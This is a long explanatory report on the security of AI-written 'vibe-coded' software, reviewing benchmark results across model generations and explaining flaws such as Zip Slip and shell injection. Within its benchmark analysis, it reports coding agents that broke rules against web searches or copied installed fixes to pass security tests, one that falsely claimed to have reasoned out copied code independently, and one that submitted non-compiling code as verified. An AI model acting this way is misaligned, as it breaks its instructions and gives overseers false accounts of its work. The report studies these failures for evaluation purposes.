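# Will the security of vibe-coded software improve as AI models advance?

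## What is vibe coding, and what would count as an improvement in its security?

Vibe coding means building software by describing the program in plain language to an AI model and accepting the code it writes with little or no reading. The person judges the result by using it. If a button is in the wrong place or the page crashes, they say so and the model tries again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a February 2025 post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced in full. His idea was to give in to the vibes and "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change, stopped reading the diffs (the line-by-line records of what a change adds and removes), and pasted error messages back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the errors. Karpathy thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", a limit that later discussions of vibe coding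 often left out.

The meaning of "vibe coding" widened within weeks. In March 2025 Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) presented it as a way for people who cannot program to make apps and websites, whereas Karpathy is an experienced programmer who had stopped looking at the code. Collins Dictionary named the term Word of the Year for 2025. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's security research, uses it for most software development through conversation with an AI, however much a human checks. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that it had become a "suitcase term", applied to both weekend hacks and disciplined professional work.

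The broad sense of vibe coding is not much use for a question about security, because it covers both people who read the code and people who don't. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) describes the older rule that a developer reviews and tests all code before release, whatever tool helped to write it. A vibe coder replaces that step with more prompts. Many programmers now let models write all their code but review it and care how it is put together, which Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, calls "agentic programming" rather than vibe coding. Karpathy has since coined a similar term, "agentic engineering", which *What is agentic engineering?* (Gutowska, 2026) defines as using engineering expertise to direct and oversee AI agents. The same model might write the same code in both settings, but with vibe coding in the narrow sense, no competent person reads the code before it reaches users,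 so the program is about as secure as the agent happened to make it.

### How a coding agent works

Most vibe coding now runs on a coding agent, which is an AI model together with a surrounding program, the harness, that lets the model act on files and run commands. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of all such agents as a loop. In outline:

1. The harness gathers the text that the model will read: the user's request, the conversation so far and the relevant parts of the project.
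2. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file, edit it or run a command.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text, including any error message or failing test.
4. The model reads the longer text and produces the next call, and so on until it judges the task done.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same process as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification lets an agent work through dozens of steps without human help, because a failed test gives it something to correct. But the agent can only correct problems that some check reveals. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that appears to work. If neither the request nor the tests address attacks, the loop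 can finish without any error message about them. Agents also differ in how much they may do before a person has to approve, and Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy.

### A program that works and can still be attacked

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a crafted archive write files outside its folder.

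Suppose the importer accepts zip files from users and unpacks them into the folder `/srv/app/imports`. Each entry in a zip file has a file path and contents. The simplest code joins the folder's path to the entry's path and writes the contents there. An entry with the path `reports/may.txt` ends up at `/srv/app/imports/reports/may.txt`, as it should.

Now an attacker builds an archive and gives one entry the path `../../evil.sh`. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". The importer joins the pieces as before, the operating system goes up two folders, and the file lands at `/srv/evil.sh`, outside the upload folder. The attacker can now put any file wherever the importer has permission to write. They might run their own code by overwriting a program that the server runs later, or add an account to a password file. This type of flaw is called path traversal, and MITRE's *CWE-22*, the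 standard reference entry for it, lists both outcomes. The archive version is called "Zip Slip", and Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* notes that it can affect many other archive formats, including tar, rar and 7z.

A functional test of the importer uploads an ordinary archive and checks that the right files appear in the right folder. The unsafe importer passes, and so does a safe one that works out where each file would land and rejects any that would land outside the folder. Adding another hundred ordinary archives would not distinguish the two importers, because no ordinary archive contains a path that leads out of the folder. A security test, which only the safe importer passes, uploads the crafted archive and checks that no new file has appeared elsewhere on the server.

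Security tests can also miss vulnerabilities, because they try only the attacks their writers thought of. Suppose the importer deletes every `../` it finds in a path. That defeats the attack above, but MITRE points out that such a filter turns the string `.../...//` into `../`. The importer would pass a test that tries only the plain attack, yet still be vulnerable.

Wu and colleagues recorded a similar real case. They asked six agents to write a missing part of a Java application that imports settings from an uploaded zip archive. The agent running Kimi-K3 wrote a test program with 33 checks and repaired the handling of corrupt archives, although nobody had pointed out that problem. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The code read the text inside the archive in a way that let a specially marked entry make the server create objects of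 the attacker's choosing, and through them write files. None of the agent's 33 checks tried hostile input. Two other agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, used a restricted version of the same text reader and passed both sets of tests.

### Three pass rates

Researchers need common names for kinds of flaw to compare such results. The standard catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE publishes. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. Each type of weakness has a number. Path traversal, the importer's flaw, is CWE-22, and a password written directly into the source code is CWE-798. Path traversal ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific flaw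 in a specific product receives a CVE identifier instead, once it is publicly known.

A benchmark of secure coding gives an agent many tasks and runs both kinds of test on each result, which yields three figures:

- The functional pass rate is the share of tasks where the code does what the request described.
- The security pass rate is the share where the code shows none of the flaws tested for, whether or not it works.
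- The joint pass rate is the share where the code both works and passes the security tests.

The joint rate is needed alongside the security rate because, as Wu and colleagues observe, an agent that implements nothing passes every security test. For example, a program that imports no archives cannot import a malicious one.

The following table uses made-up numbers for two imaginary agents, each attempting the same ten tasks.

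| Made-up results on ten tasks | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works and passes the security tests | 4 | 5 |
| Works but fails the security tests | 4 | 5 |
| Does not work, passes the security tests | 1 | 0 |
| Does not work, fails the security tests | 1 | 0 |
| **Functional pass rate** | 80% | 100% |
| **Security pass rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **Joint pass rate** | 40% | 50% |

The newer agent's joint rate is ten points higher, but only because more of its programs work. Half of its working programs are secure, the same share as for the older agent. The number of programs that work but can be attacked, which are the ones a vibe coder is likely to put online, has risen from four to five. A rise in the joint rate therefore has to be read alongside the functional rate.

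Papers also use the same name for different measures. Wu and colleagues use "SecPass" for the security pass rate, while *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the joint pass rate. The older agent above would therefore have a SecPass of 50% by the first definition and 40% by the second. With real agents the difference can be small. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, only 40 of 2,700 attempts passed the security tests but failed the functional ones.

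The quality of the tests probably matters more. Wu and colleagues started from an existing collection of vulnerabilities and found that many of its security tests searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. They wrote new tests that attack the running program, and kept a set of tests only if the known vulnerable version failed the security test and the repaired version passed it.

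Measurements of this kind are older than the term vibe coding. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where the obvious continuation could introduce a particular weakness, and had Copilot complete each one in up to 25 ways. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. One scenario called for Python code to unpack a tar archive safely. This is the same problem as the importer's, and all seven usable completions were vulnerable.

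That 40% is easy to misread next to newer figures. It is a failure rate, whereas a security pass rate would count the roughly 60% of completions that lacked the targeted flaw. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the one CWE that its scenario targeted. They did not check whether the code worked, so the study gives no rate for code that was both working and secure. They also chose scenarios where such flaws could easily arise, so the figure does not estimate the flaw rate across everything Copilot wrote.

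### Four meanings of "improvement"

People who ask whether better models will make vibe-coded software more secure may mean any of four things, and some of these can improve while others get worse.

The simplest kind of improvement would be fewer flaws per task, meaning that when a newer and an older model are given the same requests, a larger share of the newer model's programs withstand the same attacks. Benchmarks are built for this comparison, and anyone with access to both models can run it.

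A pass rate doesn't measure how serious the remaining flaws are, because it normally counts a task as failed whether the flaw leaks a harmless file name or gives an attacker control of the server. For path traversal alone, MITRE lists consequences ranging from reading a file to executing the attacker's code. GitHub's *Arbitrary file access during archive extraction ("Zip Slip")*, part of the documentation for a tool that scans code for flaws, gives the archive version a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. A model that stopped making a dozen kinds of minor mistake but still wrote importers like the one above would score much better on a benchmark without being much safer to rely on. The risk also depends on how the software is used. An importer that only its author uses has hardly anyone to attack it, and Fowler sees the considerable risks in vibe-coded software that many people use or that has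 access to sensitive information.

The total number of flaws in the software people use depends partly on how much software there is. Suppose, with made-up figures again, that the average vibe-coded program goes from four flaws to two while the number of such programs in use grows from 1,000 to 3,000. The average program has improved, but the total has risen from 4,000 flaws to 6,000. A single advance in models could cause both changes, since an agent that completes more of what people ask for gives them more programs to put online. Surveys of existing apps don't establish the total by themselves. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them, but that share doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many such applications exist.

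Last, improvement depends on how the software fares against its attackers. A flaw does harm when someone finds and exploits it, and models are getting better at doing both. Wu and colleagues note that researchers have recently begun to study these offensive skills, with benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitGym that test whether an agent can reproduce a vulnerability or write a working attack. If these skills spread faster than secure coding, a program could be compromised sooner than its predecessor even if it has fewer flaws. Security could also improve, because owners can use the same agents to find and repair flaws before release. Pass rates can't distinguish between these outcomes, which depend on how quickly attackers and owners each act on the same flaw.

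## Have newer models written more secure code?

The best models now write more secure code than the best models of 2024 did. But the gains are uneven, and the average in the best-known series of tests hardly changed until October 2026. Much of the evidence comes from Veracode, Checkmarx and Endor Labs, which sell security tools and so have a commercial reason to report that AI-written code needs checking. University researchers running similar tests have also found many programs that work but are open to attack.

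### Veracode's tests since 2025

Veracode has given successive models the same kind of short coding task since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a set of 80 tasks. In each, a model completes a function based on a comment about what the function should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, where text from a user becomes part of a database command; cross-site scripting (XSS), where the text runs as a script in another visitor's browser; log injection, where it adds false entries to the program's log; and the use of a weak cryptographic algorithm.

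The comments don't mention security, and a model can write each function safely or unsafely. Veracode's 2025 report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, gives the example of a database query, where a model can use a prepared statement, which keeps the user's text separate from the command, or paste the text straight into the command. Veracode's scanner then searches the finished code for the flaw without running it. The score is therefore a security pass rate. Veracode also reports whether the code is syntactically valid, but not whether it works.

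Newer models have improved much more at writing valid code than at writing secure code. The share of their code that was valid rose from about 50% in 2023 to 95% in early 2026, while the security pass rate stayed between 45% and 55%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, put the average security pass rate at 56%, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for that report, counted more than 100 models over four rounds of testing.

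Veracode's October 2026 update was the first to report a clear gain. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the average score across the 18 models tested rose to 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and the lowest scores were between 44% and 50%.

| Security pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
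| Best models | 70–72% (GPT-5 reasoning models) | 68% (GPT-5.5) | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol) |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The 73% is one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) measured for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. That is a difference of less than one task, since each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points. Veracode (2026) called the 73% a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", but GPT-5 had also scored above 68% in the October results, at 70%. Both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

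The July dip doesn't show that any particular model got worse, because that round covered 11 newly tested models. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) nonetheless summed it up as "Even the best got worse". The four-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 Mini amounts to only about three tasks.

### What the average hides

The average score across many models can stay flat while some of them improve a lot. In Veracode's October 2025 round, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% on the same kind of test. OpenAI's best scores over the same year were 72%, 68% and 73%. OpenAI's gain came in one step with the GPT-5 reasoning models, and Anthropic's models have since caught up. So "stalled" fairly describes the average up to July and OpenAI's best scores after GPT-5, but not Anthropic's models.

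The average also depends on which models Veracode includes. As Vonk points out, the rise from 56% to 62% compares 11 models with a different group of 18, so some of the increase may come from adding stronger models to the list. The average gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of users. Someone choosing a coding agent today learns more from the scores of the few models they might pick.

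Vonk found that the 18 individual scores do average 62%, but the four flaw types in the table average only 50.4%. With equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, these figures should match. The earlier rounds have the same mismatch. The spring figures for the four flaws average 49%, against a headline of 55%. This may be because the breakdowns include models from earlier rounds. If so, the newest models may have improved at avoiding XSS by much more than three points, because the older results would make the change look smaller. Veracode hasn't published the weighting, so the table is weak evidence about which flaws the newest models have learned to avoid.

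Model size made little difference in Veracode's July figures. Large models averaged 53%, and medium and small models both averaged 51%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general-purpose ones (51% against 52%). Reasoning models did slightly better than the rest (56% against 51%). In October large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, the first time Veracode had seen a clear difference by size.

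### Tests that attack the running code

A scanner that reads code without running it can only find weaknesses that match its rules, and it also flags some safe code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on code by GitHub Copilot in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people inspecting the same samples found it in 74%. Newer models may write code in styles that a scanner handles better or worse, in which case these errors could distort the measured trend across generations.

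Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided the problem by running each program against an attack. They tested 32 models, covering three successive versions from each of seven families: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and five Chinese families whose weights anyone can download. They did not test Claude. The models completed 119 short functions from a benchmark called CWEval, across five programming languages, without being reminded about security. Each model attempted each function 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs.

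In every family, the newest version had a higher joint pass rate (the share of attempts that were both functional and secure) than the first. For Gemini, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94%, and the reported gaps between the functional and joint rates imply that the joint rate rose from about 38% to 66%. However, the share of all attempts that worked but could be attacked fell only from about 31% to 28%. A smaller proportion of the newer model's working programs were insecure, but it produced more working programs overall.

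OpenAI's models did better on this measure. The share of attempts that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Veracode's scores follow the same pattern, with a large gain at GPT-5 and none after it. The two groups used different tasks and detection methods, so neither result is likely to be a quirk of the test.

In these attacks, log injection stayed near its maximum in every model family and version, which matches Veracode's scanner results. XSS rates varied far more. OpenAI's newest flagship had no XSS flaws in its working programs, and Google's had many fewer than before, but Alibaba's Qwen models remained vulnerable almost every time. Veracode's 18% average for XSS is therefore not a reliable estimate for a particular model.

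Some new versions brought back flaws that their predecessors had nearly eliminated. Gemini 3.1 Pro again wrote code that runs user input as code, and its rate of integer overflows (calculations whose results don't fit in the memory set aside for them) rose from almost zero to the highest among the newest models. In another task, older models searched a text for an exact phrase, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the phrase as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This makes the search more flexible, but an attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can make it use enormous computing resources.

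Smaller versions of a model were often less secure than larger ones. Nine of 22 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the smaller model was less secure in eight of those. This is consistent with the weak size effect Veracode found, because averaging across many companies' models can hide differences between models from the same company. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper version of GPT-5.6 Sol, was also less secure than the older GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 flaw types the researchers examined most closely.

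### From short functions to real projects

Completing one function is a small part of what a coding agent does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark, SusVibes, around changes to real projects. They constructed each task as follows:

1. They found a change in an open-source Python project that fixed a vulnerability and came with new tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the fix and removed the whole vulnerable feature.
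3. They had a language model write a request for the missing feature, without mentioning the danger.
4. They ran the agent's version against the project's ordinary tests and against the security tests, which they had revised where a test accepted only one particular solution.

The current version of SusVibes has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. The average project contains 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution to a task averages 175 lines, compared with about ten in CWEval. In one task, an agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Django's own version does some dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that the check always takes about the same time. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a version that returned immediately for those accounts. The function accepted correct passwords and rejected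 wrong ones, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed.

SusVibes launched in December 2025 with 200 tasks. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that the best result at launch came from SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, which produced functional code on 61% of tasks and code that was both functional and secure on 10.5%. On the revised set of 186 tasks, Zhao and colleagues report rates of 57.0% and 11.8% for the same agent and model when given a general security reminder. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the rate of functional and secure code only to 15.1%.

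An early comparison of two Google models gave results like those in the made-up table in the previous section. With SWE-agent, the joint rate nearly doubled, from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 12.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the functional rate doubled too, so the secure share of working code stayed at about 35%.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, an independent research organisation, reran SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets, on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, and that 24% to 36% of answers were both working and secure. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Checkmarx initiated and funded the study but left its design and conclusions to Kabanov's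 organisation.

Checkmarx instead describes the 24–36% as the share of working code that was secure. If so, the share of answers that both worked and were secure would be somewhat lower, between about 20% and 34%. Either way, most working answers still contained the flaw the task was designed to expose.

Kabanov's results suggest that security improved from a very low level but remained far behind functionality, though they are usually cited as evidence that security has stood still. The 200 tasks and the 61% both match SusVibes at launch, when the best agent had a joint rate of 10.5%. If that is the right baseline, the joint rate at least roughly doubled, and the secure share of working code rose from about one in six to between a quarter and two-fifths.

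Kabanov also tested ways to close the gap. Asking for secure code added only one to eight points on the repository tasks, and asking the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without improving security. Making the model write a threat model first raised the joint rate to 43–49%, and a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56% but used four to five times as much computing power. In several cases a model named the right defence in its plan and then left it out of the code. Models can therefore score higher than they do by default, but a vibe coder who types only a request gets something close to the default.

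Endor Labs keeps a running leaderboard, the Agent Security League, of commercial agents' scores on SusVibes. The table shows the scores for Anthropic's models, all run in Claude Code. The scores up to May come from Compagna (2026), *Recall, not reasoning*, and the November scores come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column is the joint rate divided by the functional rate.

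| Model in Claude Code | Tested (2026) | Functional | Joint | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

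From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the joint rate rose mainly because more of the code worked. With Opus 4.7, the working code itself became more secure. Fable 5.2's November score of 36.9% is much higher again, but Fable 5.1 had already reached the same score. Between those two versions, cost fell by 72% and the median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to 1.9.

Better models may not account for the whole jump from 14.5% to 36.9%. In June, Compagna wrote that Endor Labs would use a strengthened version of SusVibes in future runs and was working on a new way of scoring them. Either change could have affected the results. The rate also varies with the agent. Opus 4.8 had a joint rate of 14.5% in Claude Code and 20.7% in Cursor, a rival coding tool.

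### Fixes that models remember

Another difficulty with SusVibes is that models may have seen the solutions in training. Zhao and colleagues took every task from a public project whose developers had already published a secure solution. A model trained on that solution can pass the security test by reproducing it, without identifying the vulnerability. This doesn't help people who are building new apps, because their apps have no published fix.

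Compagna found that this happened often. When Endor Labs first tested Claude Opus 4.8, the joint rate was 23.5% in Claude Code and 24.7% in Cursor, and the Cursor result would have been the best on the leaderboard. Compagna inspected the solutions and found comments hundreds of characters long that matched the published fixes word for word. Some solutions contained the same typos as the original, or the catalogue number of a vulnerability that the agent had not been told about. After Endor Labs tightened its checks and corrected its scoring, the rates fell to 14.5% in Claude Code and 20.7% in Cursor.

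Across the leaderboard, Compagna confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered an existing fix rather than written its own. In 137 of them, the model had recalled the fix from training. In most of the others, the agent had searched the web or the project's history, although the instructions prohibited this. In six cases, the agent found a repaired copy of the software installed on the test machine. One agent read such a copy, wrote that it confirmed what the agent had "reasoned out independently", and then reproduced the code character for character. The agent's earlier work contained no such reasoning.

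Scoring errors also made the results harder to interpret. The original method counted how many tests failed but didn't always check which ones. In a task from Pillow, an image-processing library, an agent passed despite failing the one test that mattered for security.

Newer models seem to recall published fixes more often. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the published fix, compared with 28 confirmed cases of all kinds for Opus 4.8 in the same agent. On a benchmark the size of SusVibes, 63 solutions is about a third of the tasks. Without a correction, newer models would appear to write more secure code partly because they recall more fixes. The removals may also explain why Fable 5.2 has a lower functional rate than several older models.

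The correction can understate or overstate a model's ability. It counts a recalled fix as a failure, even though the model might have found a secure solution anyway. It would probably miss a fix that the model remembered but wrote differently, and so count it as a success. Compagna suggests renaming and rearranging the projects' code so that a model can't recognise them. Testing on vulnerabilities that became public after a model's training would also help, but each new model would need a newer set.

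Recall might also explain part of the difference between Kabanov's scores and the leaderboard. The four models that Kabanov tested had corrected joint rates of 14.5% to 24.0% on the leaderboard in June, compared with 24% to 36% in Kabanov's tests. But the two groups may also have used different agents, test versions and scoring, so the effect of recall alone is unclear. Remembering a project also doesn't guarantee a secure answer. Kabanov's models reproduced flaws that were public before the models were trained.

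### How far the results can be compared

A model's score depends heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a joint rate of 66% on CWEval's short functions but 15.1% on SusVibes. The difference comes partly from task size and partly from task selection, since SusVibes contains only features that human programmers had already got wrong.

BaxBench tests models by having them write the complete server side of a small web application and then attacking it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) cites a published joint rate of 56% for Claude Opus 4.5 and reports 61% from its own rerun. The same model reached only 8.4% on SusVibes in Claude Code. When the request named the danger to avoid, the BaxBench rates rose to 69% in the published results and 82% in the rerun, although the rerun was too small to measure that effect reliably. Opus 4.5 is several versions behind Anthropic's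 current models, so these scores don't show how the newest models perform. Wang and colleagues have since used both BaxBench and SusVibes to measure gains from security training.

Comparisons are much more reliable within one benchmark, where the tasks and scoring stay the same. In almost all of these comparisons, newer models wrote working code more often. The share of code that was both working and secure rose in all seven model families on CWEval, and it rose for Claude models on SusVibes even before the high scores of November. These gains don't come only from more code working, because the secure share of working code also rose, at least for the leading models. But Veracode's average stayed flat from 2025 to July 2026, and its October rise partly reflects a different list of models. Models have also barely improved at preventing log injection, whether their code is tested with a scanner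 or a live attack.

It is harder to tell how secure newer models' code is than whether it has become more secure. On the hardest realistic tests, even the best agents fail to produce working, secure code on most tasks. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 36.9% of tasks in the Endor Labs tests, and the best of six agents succeeded on 25.1% in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Like Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study, both benchmarks select tasks where flaws are likely, so neither figure applies to agents' code in general.

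## Why do agents that write working code leave it open to attack?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Last Secure Code Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities: 115 came from public records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java applications. Each vulnerability became three tasks of different sizes, 450 in all. In the smallest, an agent must fill in the functions that had contained the flaw, which averaged 155 lines in the original code. In the middle one, it must write whole files (1,782 lines), and in the largest, it must rebuild much or all of the project (4,120 lines).

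Each task has a specification that describes what the code must do without mentioning security. In one Java application, for example, the agents had to write the part that connects storage drives by running the system's `mount` command. The specification gave the contents of the command but not how the program should start it. Claude Fable 5 passed the parts of the command to the operating system as a list, so a folder name could only be treated as a folder name. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max joined the parts into one line of text and gave it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Both approaches connect drives correctly. But with the second, if a user enters the folder name `/data; echo hello`, the shell treats the semicolon as the end of the command and runs `echo hello` as another command. An attacker could replace `echo hello` with something harmful.

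Wu and colleagues gave six agents one attempt at each task, with no internet access and each model on its highest reasoning setting. They then ran hidden tests, averaging about 11 functional and seven security tests per vulnerability.

| Model | Functional | Joint | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
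| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Among these six models, those that were better at writing working code were not reliably better at security. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional rate and the lowest joint rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more functional tests than the others, yet its working code was about as secure as that of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded the two models at the top of the table, so these scores don't describe the best agents now available.

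### Which flaws agents avoid

The joint rate varied much more between types of flaw than between models. The next table combines the results of all six agents.

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, or uses memory it has already released | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A user's file name or upload reaches a place it should not, as in the zip importer | 24.3% |
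| Injection | A user's text becomes part of a command, database query, web page or program | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | The program turns stored text back into objects and lets the sender choose which objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | Someone can see or do things reserved for other people | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values it should reject, or requests that use up its resources | 14.6% |
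| Server-side request forgery | An attacker supplies an address and the server fetches it, reaching files or systems the attacker could not | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold, such as a password | 0.7% |

The last two rates amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144.

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents avoid the flaws that careful programming prevents whether or not the programmer has attackers in mind. One of their memory-safety tasks comes from libheif, a library for reading image files. Some images in a file are built out of others, and the code has to follow a list of references to find the original. A malicious file can leave that list empty. Five of the six agents wrote code that handles an empty list. Qwen3.8-Max never discussed the possibility in its working notes, but it wrote the loop in the usual way, which includes a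 check for an empty list. GPT-5.6-Sol's code took the first item without checking that there was one, as the original vulnerable code had done, and crashed.

To avoid the flaws at the bottom of the table, an agent has to decide what the software should allow, because the specification doesn't settle it. In one such task, the agents had to add a nine-line structure to syft, a tool that lists the components inside a piece of software. The structure holds the settings for a signing key and its password. According to the specification, these settings appear in syft's reports, but it left open the labels that control whether each field is printed. All six agents copied the labels used for neighbouring settings, and the password then appeared in reports that syft's users often publish. Claude Fable 5 even confirmed that the new settings appeared in the report and called this correct. The official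 fix changes only the labels, so the hard part is noticing that one field is a secret.

Research on complete applications supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) identifies security requirements the user never stated as one of eight recurring causes of vulnerabilities. According to a talk abstract from AppSec Day Israel (2026), the security firm Tenzai had five coding agents each build the same three applications and found 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications. None was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, two of the best-known types.

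By contrast, the joint rate for SQL injection was only 19.4% on Wu and colleagues' tasks. Task selection probably explains much of the difference. An agent building an ordinary app can use the standard safe way to query a database, whereas Wu and colleagues chose places where earlier programmers had got it wrong.

Their explanation also fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Within the injection group, the joint rate was 34.7% for operating-system commands, as in the `mount` example, but 4.9% for code injection, where the program runs a user's text as code. The agents also did better on missing authentication (33.3%), which is a question of policy, than on one kind of memory error (13.9%), although each of those rates is based on only two vulnerabilities. Programming language also complicates the comparison, because nearly all the C tasks involve memory safety, while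 the Java, Go and PHP tasks mostly involve flaws in web applications.

### Thirty-three checks and no attack

The settings importer from the first section shows how an agent can work carefully and still miss the danger. The missing Java file exports an application's settings as a zip archive of YAML files and reads such archives back in. YAML is a plain-text format that people often use for settings. The specification required each file to be "parsed as YAML into a mapping", meaning a set of names and values, and left the method to the agent. Kimi-K3 proceeded as follows:

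1. It read the specification and eleven other files, then wrote the missing 207 lines. To read the YAML, it called a Java library named SnakeYAML with its default settings.
2. It tried to build the project and failed, because the build tool needed the internet. It found copies of the required libraries on the machine and compiled everything with those.
3. It wrote a test program and noticed that a corrupt archive produced a report of a successful import with no entries. It rewrote that part of the code.
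4. It extended the test program from 27 checks to 33, ran them all successfully and submitted the file after about 19 minutes.

The vulnerability was in the first step. A tag in a YAML file can name a Java class, and SnakeYAML's default reader creates an object of that class. The four hidden security tests uploaded archives with such tags. Three made the server create a file, and the fourth made it contact an address the testers controlled. The restricted reader that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used, `SafeConstructor`, is in the same library and rejects the tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3.

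Kimi-K3 found the problem with corrupt archives because the specification described what should happen when an archive can't be read, and the agent could compare its program's behaviour with that description. The specification did not describe hostile archives, so the agent had no equivalent description to check against, and all 33 of its checks passed.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the same task for a much simpler reason. Its file called a function that doesn't exist, so it could not compile. The agent saw the build fail, blamed the network, reread its own code and submitted it as verified.

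### More steps and different models

Wu and colleagues found no tendency for agents that took more steps to do better, which is some evidence against the idea that agents miss flaws because they stop too early. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps per task and had the highest joint rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many steps. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as working but vulnerable ones. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which used noticeably more steps in their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

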